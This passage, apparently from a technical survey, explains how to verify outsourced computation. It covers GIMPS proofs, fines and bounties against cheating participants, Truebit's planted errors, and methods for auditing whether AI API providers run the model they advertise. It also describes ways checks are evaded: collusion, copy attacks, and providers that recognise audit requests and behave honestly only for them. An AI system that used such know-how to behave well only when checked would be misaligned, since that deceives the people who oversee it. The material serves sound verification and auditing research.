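Varying the number of copies deters cheating better than it corrects errors. At d = 0.5, half of the tasks have only one answer, and the scheme cannot detect whether that answer is wrong. The supervisor relies on a 75% risk of being caught to deter participants from cheating, but that risk does not prevent accidental errors, such as those caused by an overheated processor.

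### Reshuffling a long calculation

Ringers do not work for a long chain of steps in which each step depends on the one before, and repeating the whole chain doubles the computation. Szajda and colleagues suggest a scheme that needs less computation, in which several chains are shared among slightly more participants than there are chains.

Suppose there are five participants and four tasks, and the supervisor divides each task into five segments.

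1. The supervisor gives each participant a starting value. Since there are only four tasks, two participants receive the same one.
2. Each participant computes the first segment and returns the value it ends with.
3. The supervisor compares the two values that should be identical.
4. It shuffles the four intermediate values and hands them out again as starting values for the next segment, so that a different pair of participants may now share a task.
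5. It repeats this until all five segments are finished.

In each segment, two of the five participants have their work compared, so a cheat has a 40% chance of being in the pair. The supervisor catches someone who cheats in all five segments with probability 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The comparisons add 25% to the total work, compared with 100% for full duplication.

A participant who cheats only once has a 60% chance of escaping detection, however many segments there are. With ten participants and nine tasks, the chance rises to 80%. Catching a single act of cheating with 90% probability would require 1.82 times the original work, almost as much as doing everything twice.

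An undetected error also does more harm here than in a batch of separate tasks, because the wrong value becomes the starting value for the next segment. Later participants may compute everything correctly and agree with each other, but the final answer will still be wrong.

The supervisor must also collect all the values for one segment before it can hand out the next, so the slowest participant holds up the rest. This is a serious drawback in volunteer computing, where people switch their machines off whenever they like.

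### From double-checking to proofs

The Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search (GIMPS) has checked long chains of this kind since 1996. Its volunteers look for prime numbers of the form 2ᴾ − 1. For each candidate, a computer starts with a small number and squares it millions of times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by the candidate, and one mistake anywhere in the chain can make the search miss a prime.

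For almost 25 years, GIMPS repeated every primality test in full. According to its *Mathematics and Research Strategy*, the server stored the last 64 binary digits of each test's final value and compared them with those from a second run. If the digits differed, volunteers ran the test again until two results matched. Almost no candidates are prime, so a cheat could easily guess the result of a test without running it, but could not easily guess the 64 digits.

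GIMPS also guarded against two machines making the same mistake. The program shifted the digits of the starting value by a random amount, so the two runs worked with completely different data. This made a bug very unlikely to produce the same wrong result twice. GIMPS could take the opposite approach to BOINC, which chooses similar machines, because its arithmetic has one exact answer.

The double-checks were necessary because about 1.5% of tests were wrong even when the program had reported no serious errors, and about half were wrong when it had reported some. But each double-check took as long as the original test. The project gave this work to slower computers, so it was usually done about eight years later, and a missed prime could stay hidden until then.

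GIMPS replaced this system in two stages, starting in 2018 with a different primality test and a method by Robert Gerbicz that lets a computer detect its own hardware errors as it runs. This made results more than 99.999% reliable, but the project still needed double-checks because self-checking does not protect against a faulty program or a forged result.

In the second stage, in September 2020, each volunteer's computer produced a short proof that its result was correct, using a method by Krzysztof Pietrzak.

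1. The volunteer claims that T squarings turn a starting value x into a final value y, and also supplies the value z from halfway through.
2. There are now two shorter claims: T/2 squarings turn x into z, and another T/2 turn z into y.
3. A random number r combines them into one: T/2 squarings turn xʳ·z into zʳ·y. If either of the shorter claims is false, the combined claim is almost certainly false too.
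4. The same procedure halves the combined claim again. After eight rounds, only 1/256 of the squarings remain, and the verifier does these itself.

The random numbers come from hashing the values the volunteer supplied, so the volunteer cannot choose convenient ones. No second participant has to repeat the test, and it does not matter whether the volunteer is honest, careless or part of a group.

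GIMPS says that verifying a proof takes less than 0.5% of the work of repeating the test, and it expected the change to nearly double the project's output in the long run. An ordinary result is a few bytes, but GIMPS tells volunteers that a result with a proof requires them to upload several hundred megabytes, which typically adds up to about a gigabyte a month. It suggests that people with old computers and little disk space double-check earlier results instead.

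Many of those remain. GIMPS stopped handing out first-time tests of the old kind in April 2021, when it had a backlog of several years. Volunteers did not finish double-checking all the candidates below the 50th known Mersenne prime until September 2025, more than seven years after that prime was discovered.

Pietrzak's method applies to repeated squaring and relies on the algebra in step 3. Climate models and protein simulations have no such shortcut, so projects that run them still have to compare answers. GIMPS also still repeats the computation for its most important results. In October 2024, after a test on a graphics processor in Dublin indicated that 2¹³⁶²⁷⁹⁸⁴¹ − 1 was probably prime, the project spent a week confirming it with several different programs on several types of hardware.

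## Setting rewards, fines and bounties

A supervisor that cannot quickly verify results, and does not want to compute everything twice, can try to make cheating unprofitable. Golle and Mironov used milestone payments to do this for key searches. Belenkiy and colleagues worked out the rewards and fines for any task that the supervisor can repeat exactly.

### How large a fine has to be

In their model, the supervisor checks a fraction c of all results and pays a reward r for each result it accepts. If it finds a wrong result, it pays nothing for it and takes a fine f from what the participant has already earned or deposited.

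The participant can run the prescribed program or use a shortcut that gives the right answer with probability q. The supervisor catches a wrong answer only if it checks that task, so the chance of being caught is p = c(1 − q). The participant's expected gain is

u(q) = r(1 − p) − fp − cost(q).

The supervisor doesn't know what a shortcut costs, so Belenkiy and colleagues set the fine high enough to make a bad shortcut unprofitable even if it costs nothing. To get results that are right at least a fraction ε of the time, the supervisor needs

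f/r ≥ (1 − p)/p, where p = c(1 − ε).

Suppose a project checks 5% of results and wants at least 90% of them to be right. A participant who gets exactly 90% right fails a check on 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5%, of its tasks. This is p, so the fine must be 0.995/0.005 = 199 times the reward. With a reward of $1 and a fine of $199, a participant who guesses without computing and is right 80% of the time fails a check on 1% of its tasks. On average, it earns $0.99 and pays $1.99 in fines per task, a loss of $1.

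The fine has to be this large because a guess can be wrong only rarely, and the supervisor checks few answers. In the simplified SETI@home task, a participant who always answers "no alien signal" might be right 99.9% of the time. If the supervisor checks 5% of answers, it would catch a wrong one on average once in 20,000 tasks, so the fine would have to be 19,999 times the reward to make this guess unprofitable.

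Fines of this size are hard on honest participants. Participants must be able to cover the fine, so if it is 199 times the pay for a task, a newcomer needs a deposit of that amount. A machine that makes mistakes at the average rate Kondo and colleagues measured, 0.2%, would also lose about 2% of its earnings, in rare losses of 200 tasks' pay each. The worst machine they measured, which got almost 10% of its results wrong, would lose nearly everything it earned.

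### Asking for the intermediate steps

A much smaller fine is enough if the participant cannot guess what it has to return. Belenkiy and colleagues require the participant to send a hash of all the computation's intermediate states along with the answer. When the supervisor checks a task, it runs the same program and compares the hashes. A participant who guesses that the answer is "no" must then also guess the hash, which might be 160 bits long.

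The minimum ratio f/r falls to 1/c, which is 20 at a checking rate of 5%. The guarantee is also stronger, because a profit-maximising participant runs the prescribed program on every task as long as the reward exceeds the cost of the work. With a $1 reward and a $20 fine, each guess loses 5 cents on average. A participant who guesses only some tasks earns a weighted average of this loss and the honest profit, and so does best by computing them all.

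The method assumes that no one can produce the same intermediate states with less computation. It also rejects correct answers that a participant reached in a better way, so the "optimized" SETI@home client might have failed even if its results were accurate. If the program uses random numbers, the supervisor has to supply the seed. Hashing also adds work, and Pham, Khouzani and Cid (2014) point out in *Optimal Contracts for Outsourced Computation* that if the task is itself to hash a long string, hashing the intermediate steps takes at least as much computation as the task.

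### Two participants and a bounty

The supervisor can avoid most of the recomputation that a 5% checking rate requires by giving each task to two participants and recomputing it only if their answers differ. If a fraction h of participants are always honest, a cheat has an honest partner with probability h, so h takes the place of the checking rate. Even if only 5% are always honest, a fine of about 20 times the reward is enough to deter cheating.

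The supervisor can also recompute a fraction t of the tasks on which both answers agree. A cheat then escapes only if its partner is lazy too and the supervisor does not recompute the task, so the chance of catching it is 1 − (1 − h)(1 − t). For h = 10% and t = 5%, this is 14.5%. Belenkiy and colleagues' formula for this case gives 22%, because it is the probability that the supervisor investigates any pair, including honest pairs checked at random. A supervisor who relied on it would set the fine at about 3.5 times the reward instead of the necessary 5.9 times or so.

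A harder case is one in which nobody is honest by nature. Suppose the reward and the fine are both $1, honest work costs 60 cents, and a free shortcut gives the right answer half the time. Two lazy participants who use the same shortcut return the same answer, so the supervisor pays both without checking. A participant's expected profit then depends on what its partner does:

| | Partner honest | Partner lazy, no bounty | Partner lazy, $2 bounty |
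|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | $0.40 | $0.40 | $1.40 |
| Lazy | $0.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |

Without a bounty, each participant earns more by matching its partner's behaviour, whether honest or lazy. There are therefore two stable outcomes, or Nash equilibria, in which neither participant can gain by changing its behaviour alone. The supervisor would prefer both to be honest, but the participants earn more when both are lazy.

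Belenkiy and colleagues remove the second outcome with a bounty. When two answers differ, the supervisor recomputes the task and pays an extra amount b to whoever was right. An honest participant with a lazy partner collects it whenever the partner's shortcut fails, which happens with probability 1 − q. A bounty of at least r/(1 − q), here $2, is always enough to make honest work pay better whatever the partner does. If everyone then works honestly, all answers agree and the supervisor never pays a bounty.

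Guessable answers are a problem here too. Their theorem requires only a positive fine, which is enough if guesses almost never succeed. But if the shortcut gave the right answer 90% of the time, a lazy participant with an honest partner would earn, on average, 90 cents minus a tenth of the fine. The fine would have to exceed $5 to make honesty the better choice, and the bounty would have to be $10.

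A large bounty also lets someone who holds both accounts profit by computing the answer once, returning it from one account and returning a wrong answer from the other. This costs one fine and one reward but earns the bounty, so the bounty should not exceed the fine and the reward combined. With a $10 bounty and a $1 reward, the fine should be at least $9.

### Saboteurs who have to stay solvent

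A saboteur also has to cover its fines, so their size limits how often it can cheat. Belenkiy and colleagues let p be the chance of being caught on a wrong result, and define d as p multiplied by the fine-to-reward ratio. A saboteur can return wrong results on at most 1/(p + d) of its tasks.

At p = 5%, a fine of 20 times the reward gives d = 1 and a limit of 95%, so the fine that deters a lazy participant does little against a saboteur. Raising the fine to 100 times the reward gives d = 5 and lowers the limit to 20%. If 5% of participants are saboteurs, the supervisor then accepts wrong answers on less than 1% of tasks. This holds only if saboteurs cannot pay their fines with money from elsewhere.

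With two participants per task and d = 5, Belenkiy and colleagues conclude that a ratio of 25 or less is usually enough. They estimate that even if 75% of participants are malicious, at most 10% of accepted results will be bogus and the supervisor will do about 15% more work. If only 5% are malicious, they expect almost no bogus results and about 5% more work.

The 10% figure cannot apply to saboteurs who coordinate. If one group controls 75% of the participants, its members receive both copies of 56% of tasks. They can return the same wrong answer on those tasks without being fined, because the supervisor rechecks only when answers differ. A group with 5% of the participants would receive both copies of only 0.25% of tasks.

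Colluders can also try to waste the supervisor's time. When several of them receive the same task, one returns a wrong answer and pays the fine, while the others return the right answer and earn enough in rewards to cover the fine. Because the answers differ, the supervisor has to recompute the task. Assigning each task to more participants makes this attack easier, although it makes it harder to get a wrong answer accepted.

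### When fines are capped and checking is expensive

A large enough fine would deter every profit-seeker from cheating, even if the supervisor checked very few results. But the participant may be unable to pay it, or the law may limit the penalty. Pham and colleagues therefore look for the cheapest contract that keeps participants honest when the fine cannot exceed a maximum, F, which may be zero. They assume that guesses never succeed, because participants return their intermediate steps, and that rechecks are always correct.

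To deter cheating with one participant per task, the reward plus the fine must be at least the cost of honest work divided by the checking rate. The supervisor should always use the largest fine available, because a fine costs nothing if nobody incurs it, but it can also make up for a smaller fine with a larger reward. Suppose honest work costs 400 units and the supervisor can recheck half of the tasks. With a fine of 400, the supervisor needs to pay 400 per task. With no fine, it has to pay 800. An honest participant then makes a profit of 400, and a cheat, who loses the reward half the time, makes the same on average.

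The supervisor can also duplicate some of the tasks instead of rechecking them. In an example from Pham and colleagues, a recheck costs 250 units and honest work again costs 400. Their formulas give the following rates and total costs per task, with a reward of 400 throughout:

| Maximum fine | Rechecking only | Duplication only |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 50% of tasks, cost 525 | 33% of tasks, cost 533 |
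| 600 | 40% of tasks, cost 500 | 25% of tasks, cost 500 |
| 2,000 | 17% of tasks, cost 442 | 9% of tasks, cost 436 |

Duplication is the better choice when fines are high, even though each extra copy costs more than a recheck. A duplicated task tests two participants for 400 units, or 200 each, while a recheck tests one for 250. Duplication loses this advantage when fines are low and the supervisor has to test a large share of the work, because participants might also fake the extra copies.

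Duplication is always cheaper than rechecking if a recheck costs more than honest work. If a recheck costs less than half as much as honest work, rechecking is cheaper for as long as the supervisor has the capacity. In this example, if no fine is possible and the supervisor can recheck only half of the tasks, the best contract has the supervisor recheck that half and duplicate the rest, which costs 725, compared with 800 for duplicating everything. Pham and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, giving a task to more than two participants never lowers the cost.

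The supervisor can also save money by paying more for results that pass a check than for unchecked results. Suppose the fine is 600 and the supervisor can pay at most 1,000 at once. It can pay 1,000 for a result that was checked and found correct, and 200 for an unchecked one. It then needs to check 25% of tasks instead of 40%. The participant still earns 400 on average, and the total cost falls from 500 to about 463.

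The participant now has a reason to distrust the supervisor, which saves 800 each time it skips a check. A single unchecked result doesn't show that the supervisor is checking less often than the contract promised. Pham and colleagues solve this by having two participants supply the randomness. Each sends the supervisor a sealed random number, and the two numbers together determine whether the supervisor duplicates, rechecks or simply accepts the task. Neither participant learns the outcome until the job is over, when both can verify that the supervisor followed it.

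Even an honest supervisor can make its checks predictable. If it finishes rechecking one task and then takes the next to arrive, participants may learn when a check is due and work honestly only then. Pham and colleagues recommend picking tasks to recheck at random and storing them in a queue.

### Participants who compare notes

The savings from duplicating only some tasks depend on participants not knowing which ones are duplicated. *Incentive Engineering for Outsourced Computation in the Face of Collusion*, by Khouzani, Pham and Cid, examines what happens if participants find out. They can then do the duplicated tasks properly and make up results for the others, as a participant who recognises planted checks can. Partial duplication no longer deters cheating on the remaining tasks, so the supervisor has to recheck some of the unduplicated tasks or duplicate every task.

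If the participants also coordinate their answers, duplication without a bounty wastes money. The supervisor pays two rewards for the evidence of one answer, so it does better to hire one participant and spend its effort on rechecks. In a 2005 paper on commercial peer-to-peer computing, Yurkewych, Levine and Rosenberg had similarly shown that redundancy is worth its cost only if the supervisor can prevent collusion, including by one person with several accounts.

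Bounties can restore some of the value of a second copy. Suppose honest work costs 400, a recheck costs 1,000, the maximum fine is 400 and the supervisor can recheck half of the tasks. The supervisor gives every task to two participants and pays each of them 400 if their answers match. If the answers differ, it rechecks the task in half of the cases, pays a bounty of 1,600 to a participant proved right and fines one proved wrong. In the other half, it pays both the usual reward.

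Two colluders who return the same made-up answer earn 400 each. But a colluder who secretly does the work has an even chance of receiving 1,600 or 400, an average of 600 after costs. Each has a reason to betray the other, so their agreement is unstable. The contract costs 800 per task, compared with 900 for rechecking half of a single participant's tasks. Khouzani and colleagues note that the supervisor must be able to carry out its threat, although it never has to if the threat works.

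The bounty fails when one person owns both accounts, since nobody gains by betraying themselves. It also fails if colluders can make binding agreements, for example by posting deposits that a traitor would lose. Kong, Peikert and colleagues (2019) state in *Outsourcing Computation* that their scheme works even if participants talk to each other, as long as they cannot make binding promises about how to share their pay.

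Kong and colleagues also reduce what the supervisor has to do in a dispute. Each participant commits to the whole history of its computation with a Merkle tree. If two participants disagree, the supervisor uses the trees to find a single point of disagreement and examines only that, so it can settle a dispute over a computation it could never run itself. The winner receives a payment far larger than the ordinary reward. However, participants have to do extra work to build the trees.

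### Copied answers

Some supervisors have used a smart contract to compare answers. This is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out by fixed rules, so neither side has to trust the other to pay rewards or fines. In *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2017) used such contracts to discourage two cloud providers from colluding.

Everyone can read what participants send to a public blockchain, so the second participant can wait for the first to submit an answer and then send in the same one. The answers match and the smart contract pays both, although only one of them did the work. *Smart Contracts for Incentivized Outsourcing of Computation* (Küpçü and Safavi-Naini, 2021) shows that this "copy attack" defeats all the earlier replication schemes with proven guarantees when a smart contract runs them, because their proofs assumed that participants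 choose their answers without seeing each other's. The paper's own scheme adds two short challenge-and-response tests when the contract compares the answers, and sets rewards, fines and bounties so that honest computation is the only equilibrium.

This makes copying unprofitable but still possible. *Delegate* (Biçer and Küpçü, 2026) prevents it by having participants commit to their answers and reveal them only after everyone has committed. The scheme must be designed so that a copier can't duplicate another participant's commitment and later the revealed answer. Delegate also works with more than two participants and includes a proof that it withstands coalitions among them.

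### Why checkers need errors to find

In the schemes described so far, the supervisor checks the results or relies on a second participant who receives the same pay as the first. Many blockchain systems instead accept a result unless somebody objects within a set time, and depend on volunteers to check it. This leads to the verifier's dilemma, in which nobody has a reason to spend money checking results that everyone expects to be honest, but cheating becomes profitable once nobody checks.

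*opML* (2024), a design for running machine-learning models in this way, models the dilemma as a game between a submitter and a checker. Suppose a check costs $1, and the checker earns $80 for exposing a wrong answer and loses $20 for missing one. Checking is worthwhile only if at least 1% of answers are wrong, so in equilibrium about 1% will be wrong.

A bigger fine for the submitter doesn't reduce cheating. If cheating brings in $10 and getting caught means losing a $90 deposit, it takes at least a 10% chance of being caught to keep the submitter honest. With a $990 deposit, a 1% chance is enough, so checkers check less often. To reduce cheating, the supervisor has to make checks cheaper or pay checkers more for catching it.

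Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, deal with the problem in their design for Truebit, a market for computations on the Ethereum blockchain. They reject paying people simply to check, which gives them no reason to check carefully, and paying them only for finding errors, which attracts nobody if there seem to be no errors. Truebit therefore plants errors in about one task in 1,000 and pays a jackpot to whoever reports them.

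1. The participant who does the task, called the solver, prepares a right and a wrong answer and publishes a hash of each.
2. A random draw decides whether this task will contain a planted error. It combines a secret number that the solver fixed in advance with data from the next block of the blockchain, so only the solver learns the outcome.
3. The solver names one of the two hashes as its answer. This is the wrong one if the draw calls for an error.
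4. Checkers do the task themselves and decide whether to challenge the answer.
5. After the deadline, the solver reveals the secret number. If it planted the error, the challengers collect the jackpot and the customer still receives the right answer.

Like ringers, planted errors work only if nobody can recognise them. Publishing hashes helps, because the checker then can't tell a wrong answer from a right one without doing the computation.

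The jackpot has to pay for all the checks that find nothing. If one check costs $1 and one task in 1,000 contains a planted error, a lone checker needs a jackpot of at least $1,000 to break even. To discourage people from claiming it many times under different names, Truebit pays each of k challengers the jackpot divided by 2ᵏ⁻¹, so two challengers receive the full jackpot between them and four receive half of it.

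An attacker can exploit this rule by finding one planted error honestly and challenging it 100 times, which reduces the jackpot to almost nothing. Other checkers conclude that the work does not pay and leave, and the attacker then submits its wrong answer. As a defence, Teutsch and Reitwießner propose that checkers pick tasks at random and decide whether to stay based on the number of active deposits, not on one disappointing payout. If each task gets five honest checkers on average and they choose independently, about 0.7% of tasks still get none.

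Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that customers would pay a tax of 500% to 5,000% of the task's cost for this checking, while doing every task twice adds 100%. Customers pay the extra because Truebit has no supervisor whom everyone trusts, apart from the blockchain's own computers, which are reliable but can do very little. When a challenger disputes an ordinary answer, a search through the computation's steps narrows the disagreement to a single step, which the blockchain's computers then execute themselves. If each round of the search halves the disputed stretch, a billion steps take about 30 rounds.

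Kong and colleagues object that Truebit does not remove cheating completely, because in equilibrium participants should still, with a small probability, skip the work and report a random answer. Planted errors give checkers a reason to keep checking, but some tasks still go unchecked, so a solver can cheat and hope that no one checks the task.

Later designs test whether checkers are doing their work, instead of tempting them to do it. *Looking for Attention* (2025) proposes sending randomly chosen checkers a challenge addressed to them personally and penalizing those who answer wrongly or too late. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (2023) also considers random compulsory checks, but notes that whoever runs them needs an incentive too, unless the blockchain runs them and its users pay.

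### Deposits and outside gains

All of these schemes need a penalty that the supervisor can collect, usually from a deposit. Belenkiy and colleagues also suggest taking away credit points or services, but this works only on someone who values them. An AI model has no deposit to lose, although the company that runs it may have one.

The calculations also assume that participants maximise their expected gain. Pham and colleagues show that a contract designed for someone indifferent to risk also keeps a cautious person honest, because cheating is a gamble. There is no similar guarantee for a participant who enjoys the gamble or overestimates the chance of getting away with it.

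The most fragile assumption is that cheaters gain only the effort they save. If a wrong answer is also worth $1,000 to the participant, and the supervisor catches 5% of wrong answers, the fine has to be about $19,000 to make cheating unprofitable. Often the supervisor doesn't know about the extra gain. In an example from Teutsch and Reitwießner, a computation decides who receives 1,000 units of Ethereum's currency, but the solver has deposited only ten. The person about to lose the money could take on the task and submit a false answer just to delay the payment. Teutsch and Reitwießner see no general remedy, because the system has no way to measure what an answer is worth outside it, and they leave it to the customer to demand a larger deposit.

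## Checking that an AI provider ran the promised model

Most people who use a large language model send prompts to a company's servers and pay by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Here the participant is the company, and the model is the program it has promised to run. The company can save money by running a smaller model or by quantizing the promised one, which means storing its numbers with fewer digits.

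Some sellers appear to supply a different model from the one they advertise. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, audited "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. They found 17 of these services in the code of 187 academic papers. They tested eight models at each of three popular resellers. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers most resembled those of a different model from the one on sale. For example, one reseller's GPT-4o-mini behaved like Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download.

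### Why a mismatch is weak evidence

A customer can send the same prompt to a trusted copy of the model and compare the answers, but two honest runs often differ. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the software around it then picks one partly at random. A customer can usually turn this randomness off by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the software always take the highest-scoring token. The rounding differences that caused problems for volunteer projects can still change a token, and a single changed token can alter all the text after it.

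*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared several providers' outputs on 100 prompts with those from the researchers' own copies of two models, with random sampling turned off. The outputs never matched exactly. Even a single installation can give different outputs for the same prompt. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different outputs.

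Honest providers also use different settings, such as hidden instructions added to every prompt. An auditor therefore has to measure how much honest providers differ and set a threshold beyond that range.

### Prompts with known typical answers

The closest equivalent to a known-answer task is a prompt for which the auditor already knows how a model's answers are usually distributed. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses five prompts that each ask for a choice from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours. There is no correct choice, but every model picks some options more often than others, and these options differ between models.

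The auditor sends each prompt to a trusted copy of the promised model 1,000 times and records how often it gets each answer. It then sends each prompt to the suspect provider 50 times. A statistical test estimates the probability that an honest provider's answers would differ this much by chance, and the auditor flags the provider if that probability is 5% or less.

Miao and colleagues tried this with 16 models, substituting each one for every other. For the four models they studied most closely, the audit was correct more than 99.5% of the time. Its 250 requests cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents.

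The test is much less reliable when an honest provider changes its settings. The same DeepSeek Flash model passed at most 1% of audits after changes such as an added instruction to answer in lower case, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% under every minor change. A failed audit therefore shows that the service differs from the reference, but not that the provider has swapped the model. *AgentProv* (2026) describes the same kind of false accusation and proposes comparing which software tools a model calls instead of the text it writes.

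### Comparing samples of output

An auditor can also collect longer answers from the provider and from a trusted copy of the model, then test whether the two sets could have come from the same source. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) framed the problem this way. The test is a loose form of replication, since the answers only have to agree on average.

A provider can weaken the test by cheating on only some requests. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a quantized model with answers from the original. When 20% came from the quantized model, the test flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, which is how often it would flag an honest provider.

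*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that, in their experiments, detected substitution more often than the earlier test with the same number of paid requests. For each prompt, the tester collects one answer from the provider and many from a trusted copy of the promised model, scores each answer by how predictable its words are to the trusted copy, and records where the provider's answer ranks. If the provider runs the same model, its ranks across prompts should be spread evenly from lowest to highest.

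Zhang and colleagues checked the reliability of their reseller audit by building three honest services and three that substituted another model. The audit's 11 failures were on a test that identifies a model from its answers to specially chosen questions. In the check, this test wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions, while model equality testing wrongly flagged 4.67% and missed 18.67%. At a false-alarm rate of 3%, 24 honest services would produce fewer than one failure on average, so chance is a poor explanation for 11. Unusual settings at the resellers could still account for some of them.

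A service can also pass the identity test and still give poor answers. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service but only about 37% through each of three resellers, although the test identified the resellers' model as Gemini 2.5 Flash every time. A substituted model can also score close to the promised one on some subjects and far below it on others. Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.9% on a set of hard science questions, compared with 44.6% for GPT-4o-mini, the model it seemed to be replacing, but on competition mathematics it scored 3.3% compared with 14.4%. Customers who care about the answers should therefore test their quality as well as the model's identity.

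### Recomputing requests with the same random numbers

The classic spot-check is to recompute the provider's output, which works much better if the verifier can repeat the provider's random choices by using the same random seed. In Karvonen and colleagues' method, the software adds a random number to each possible token's score and picks the token with the highest total. A verifier who has the model and the seed can calculate the same totals.

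Suppose the verifier's totals are 7.31 for "the", 7.30 for "a" and 4.10 for "seven". An honest provider might return "a", because a tiny rounding difference can reverse the order of the first two. But "seven" is 3.21 below the top, and rounding is very unlikely to cause a gap that large. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens. It can feed in the finished answer and score all the tokens at once, which is typically three to five times as fast as generating the text again.

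To set the threshold, Karvonen and colleagues ran three models honestly on two types of graphics processor, dividing up the work in different ways. They pooled the results and judged the method at a false-alarm rate of 1%. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between provider and verifier. After about 300 tokens, or a few paragraphs, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a model quantized to 4 bits per number from one run honestly. It typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect quantization of only the model's working memory to 8 bits.

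A threshold loose enough to accept every honest machine also misses small deviations. For one of the three models, honest runs on different processors varied so much that the standard score could not reliably detect a sampling temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. The score could reliably detect this change when the provider and verifier used the same hardware and software.

In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) objects to tolerating any difference between the provider's result and the verifier's, because a cheating provider can hide extra or altered computation within the tolerance. If the provider records enough about how it ran each request, and its software avoids certain operations whose order varies, a verifier can reproduce the result exactly, even on a different model of Nvidia processor. The rounding errors are then evidence of which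 hardware and software the provider used.

Most providers do not share seeds, but none is needed when the random choice is turned off. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used this setting to send 2,000 prompts to five companies that offered Llama 3.1 8B, a model with public weights (the numbers that define it). Groq's answers were close to those of the full-precision model, and Silicon Flow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three companies' answers differed more. Two of these companies used an older template for formatting prompts, which probably explains much of the difference.

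### Sending the same requests to several vendors

Replication across providers works best if one of them is a trusted reference. Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models, so many companies can sell access to them. Moonshot's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each vendor 4,000 requests and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own service. The main score measures how well the vendor's model and Moonshot's agree on when to call an outside tool, such as a search program.

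Moonshot set its threshold by testing its own service repeatedly. For the K2 0905 version, agreement between runs averaged only 84%, and the lowest score was 82.71%, so Moonshot accepts anything above 80%. In November 2025, two of the 14 outside vendors and software packages on its list fell short, scoring 69.52% and 50.60%.

A second score measures the share of tool calls that have a valid format. Six of the 14 scored between 72% and 76%, including vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for running models. The cause is probably that these six lacked software that forces the output into the right format, which Moonshot recommends adding. A dishonest vendor is an unlikely explanation for such similar scores.

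In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot AI reports that wrong sampling settings explained many of the strange test results users sent in. Its newer verifier therefore checks the settings first. A full evaluation takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each.

Agreement between vendors can mislead when there is no trusted reference. One medical question in the reseller audit concerned a woman in labour who wanted to move to another hospital. Google's service answered correctly in all three runs, while all three resellers gave the same wrong answer every time. A majority vote would have rejected the genuine service. Zhang and colleagues could not establish why the resellers' results were so similar, but a shared supplier would produce this pattern.

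### Committing to intermediate values

A provider can also commit to its calculations when it replies, as in the commitment trees described earlier, and let an auditor choose afterwards what to examine. In *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the provider first publishes a commitment to the full-precision model. With every reply, it also sends a commitment to the scores it used to pick the tokens. The auditor poses as an ordinary customer and reveals itself only after receiving the reply. The provider must then prove how far its committed scores are from those of the full-precision model, without disclosing the model.

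Guo and colleagues set a very strict threshold for flagging a request. No honest request failed in their experiments, and they estimate the false-alarm rate at less than 1 in 100,000. The strict threshold also makes quantization hard to detect. A single audit detected an 8-bit model only 1.3% to 10.3% of the time, compared with 42% to 99% for a smaller model.

Many audits can make up for a low detection rate. Suppose a provider cheats on 10% of requests, and auditing one of those requests detects the cheating 1% of the time. Each audit then has a 0.1% chance of catching the provider, so about 3,000 audits are needed for a 95% chance. If the provider cheats on those requests by substituting a smaller model, which an audit detects 42% of the time, about 70 audits are enough. The commitments reduce the provider's output by 1% or less. Proving an audited request takes 400 to 900 times as long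 as running it, but only a tiny share of requests need a proof.

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) divides the calculation into segments. The provider commits to all the values that pass from one segment to the next, then proves that a random selection of segments is correct. Llama-2-70B has 163 segments, two of which the provider must always prove. If the auditor picks 16 of the other 161, a provider that faked half of those 161 has less than a 1 in 65,000 chance of avoiding detection. A single false segment among them would go undetected 90% of the time. Spot-checks in volunteer computing have the same weakness against a single wrong result.

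Auditors who compare intermediate values directly must also allow for small differences. *VeriLLM* (2025) reports that these values differed slightly between an Apple M4 and an Nvidia RTX 5090 running the same model, and much more when one side ran a quantized version.

### Proof of sampling

Random checks can also support a system of fines. Zhang and Wang (2024) designed such a scheme in *Proof of Sampling* for networks in which strangers' machines run AI models. They show that honest work is the scheme's only pure-strategy equilibrium, meaning one in which nobody chooses at random between honesty and cheating.

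*Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) gives the usual condition for a single request. A verifier recomputes the request with probability c, and a provider it catches loses a fraction α of its deposit S. If cheating saves an amount Δ, the deposit is large enough when

cαS ≥ Δ.

The provider is paid on delivery, so it keeps its fee even if it is caught cheating. If cheating saves one cent per request, the verifier rechecks 1% of requests, and a provider caught cheating loses half its deposit, the deposit must be at least $2 to offset the gain from cheating.

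This calculation assumes that every recheck of a bad request exposes it. If a recheck detects quantization only 1.3% of the time, as in the least favourable of Guo and colleagues' main tests, the deposit has to be about $154. False alarms matter even more. With a million requests and 10,000 rechecks, a false-alarm rate of 1% would lead to about 100 fines for an honest provider, each taking half of its remaining deposit. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, the expected number of fines is 0.1. A threshold good enough to prompt a customer to investigate may therefore be far too loose for automatic fines.

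### If the provider recognises the audit

A provider that can recognise audit requests can run the promised model for those and a cheaper one for everybody else. The audit then measures only the service that auditors get, and more tests of the same kind help little, as with any check that participants recognise. Cai and colleagues point out that a provider can defeat tests based on well-known benchmark questions in this way.

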